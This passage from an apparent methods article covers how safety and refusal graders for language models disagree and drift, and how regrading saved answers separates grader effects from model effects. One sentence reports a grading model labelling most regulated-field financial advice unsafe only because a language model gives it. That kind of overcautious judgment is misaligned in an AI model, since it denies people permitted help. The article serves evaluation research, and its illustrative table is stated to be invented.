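Switching to a different grader usually has a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label the same 35,000 or so answers. The two graders agreed on 89%, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.62, but the Llama grader labelled 87% of the answers as refusals and the Claude grader 80%. That gap of almost seven points is more than three times the gap in the 500-prompt example.

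Agreement depends heavily on the question graders are asked. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six grading models the same answers from GPT-4o mini and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders.

For English requests about violence and similar harms, alpha was 0.90 on whether the model had refused and 0.60 on whether its answer was safe. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha on safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although pairs of graders gave the same label 74% of the time. Raw agreement was that high because most of the graders labelled nearly everything safe. One of the six, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it.

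Kadadekar found a sharper split between types of grader. Two general-purpose models agreed fairly well on which answers were refusals, with a kappa of 0.69. But when Kadadekar compared them with two models trained specifically to detect unsafe content, kappa was between −0.13 and −0.26. The specialised models judged the request and answer together, so they could mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the request was harmful.

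Beyer and colleagues show that grading errors affect some models more than others, so the errors don't reliably cancel out when models are compared. They had two popular safety graders label 5.3 million answers. The gap between the graders' attack success rates varied by up to 24 points from model to model, even among models derived from the same original, and it reached 25 points for some types of attack.

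Model graders, like phrase lists, can misjudge an answer when its style changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety graders often did little better than chance on answers from unfamiliar models and attacks, though it tested them only on answers that another grader had already labelled harmful.

### Regrading the authors' saved answers

An outsider should grade the original run's saved answers with their own grader before looking for a fault in the serving stack. This separates a change in the grader from a change in the model, and it requires no new answers from the tested model. The figures below are invented.

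| Answers | Grader | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' | Authors', at the time of the paper | 92% |
| Authors' | Outsider's, today | 86% |
| Outsider's | Outsider's, today | 84% |

The published score and the outsider's score differ by eight points. Changing only the grader produces six of those points, so the stack can account for at most a small part of the gap. The outsider can then apply the paired tests to the last two rows, which use the same grader.

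Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, showed how much an unannounced change of grader can affect results. Many researchers measured offensive language with Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. In February 2023, the team rescored a well-known set of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text hadn't changed.

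The team also rescored saved answers from the 37 models in Stanford's HELM tests. HELM had been running for only about six months, but the toxicity scores of 13 models changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Researchers who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score were therefore partly comparing two versions of the scoring service. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring all the text in a comparison with the same version.

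Simple grading rules can cause large differences too. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, used McNemar's test to compare two graders on 2,250 saved conversations. A strict matching rule failed 949 conversations that a grading model passed, and passed 67 that the model failed. The success rates therefore differed by 39 percentage points on the same conversations.

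Authors who saved their model's answers but can't publish them because the answers are dangerous can regrade them with the outsider's grader and report the new rate. An open-weight grader makes this easier, since both sides can keep the same file for years. A hosted grader may change or disappear, and the GPT-4o grader in the R1 rerun might have changed between the two runs.

Even when one grader labels both sets of answers, a reviewer should read the answers behind the flips, ideally without knowing which run each came from. The 500-prompt example has at most 80 such answers. Kadadekar's manual review of batch-size flips found that most were grading errors, and a similar review here could change the result of McNemar's test. If five of the 25 apparent changes to compliance were reworded refusals, the count would be 20 against 15 and the gap would shrink from two points to one. The reviewer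 should also check a sample of the answers that got the same label in both runs, because a grader that makes the same mistake twice can hide a real change.
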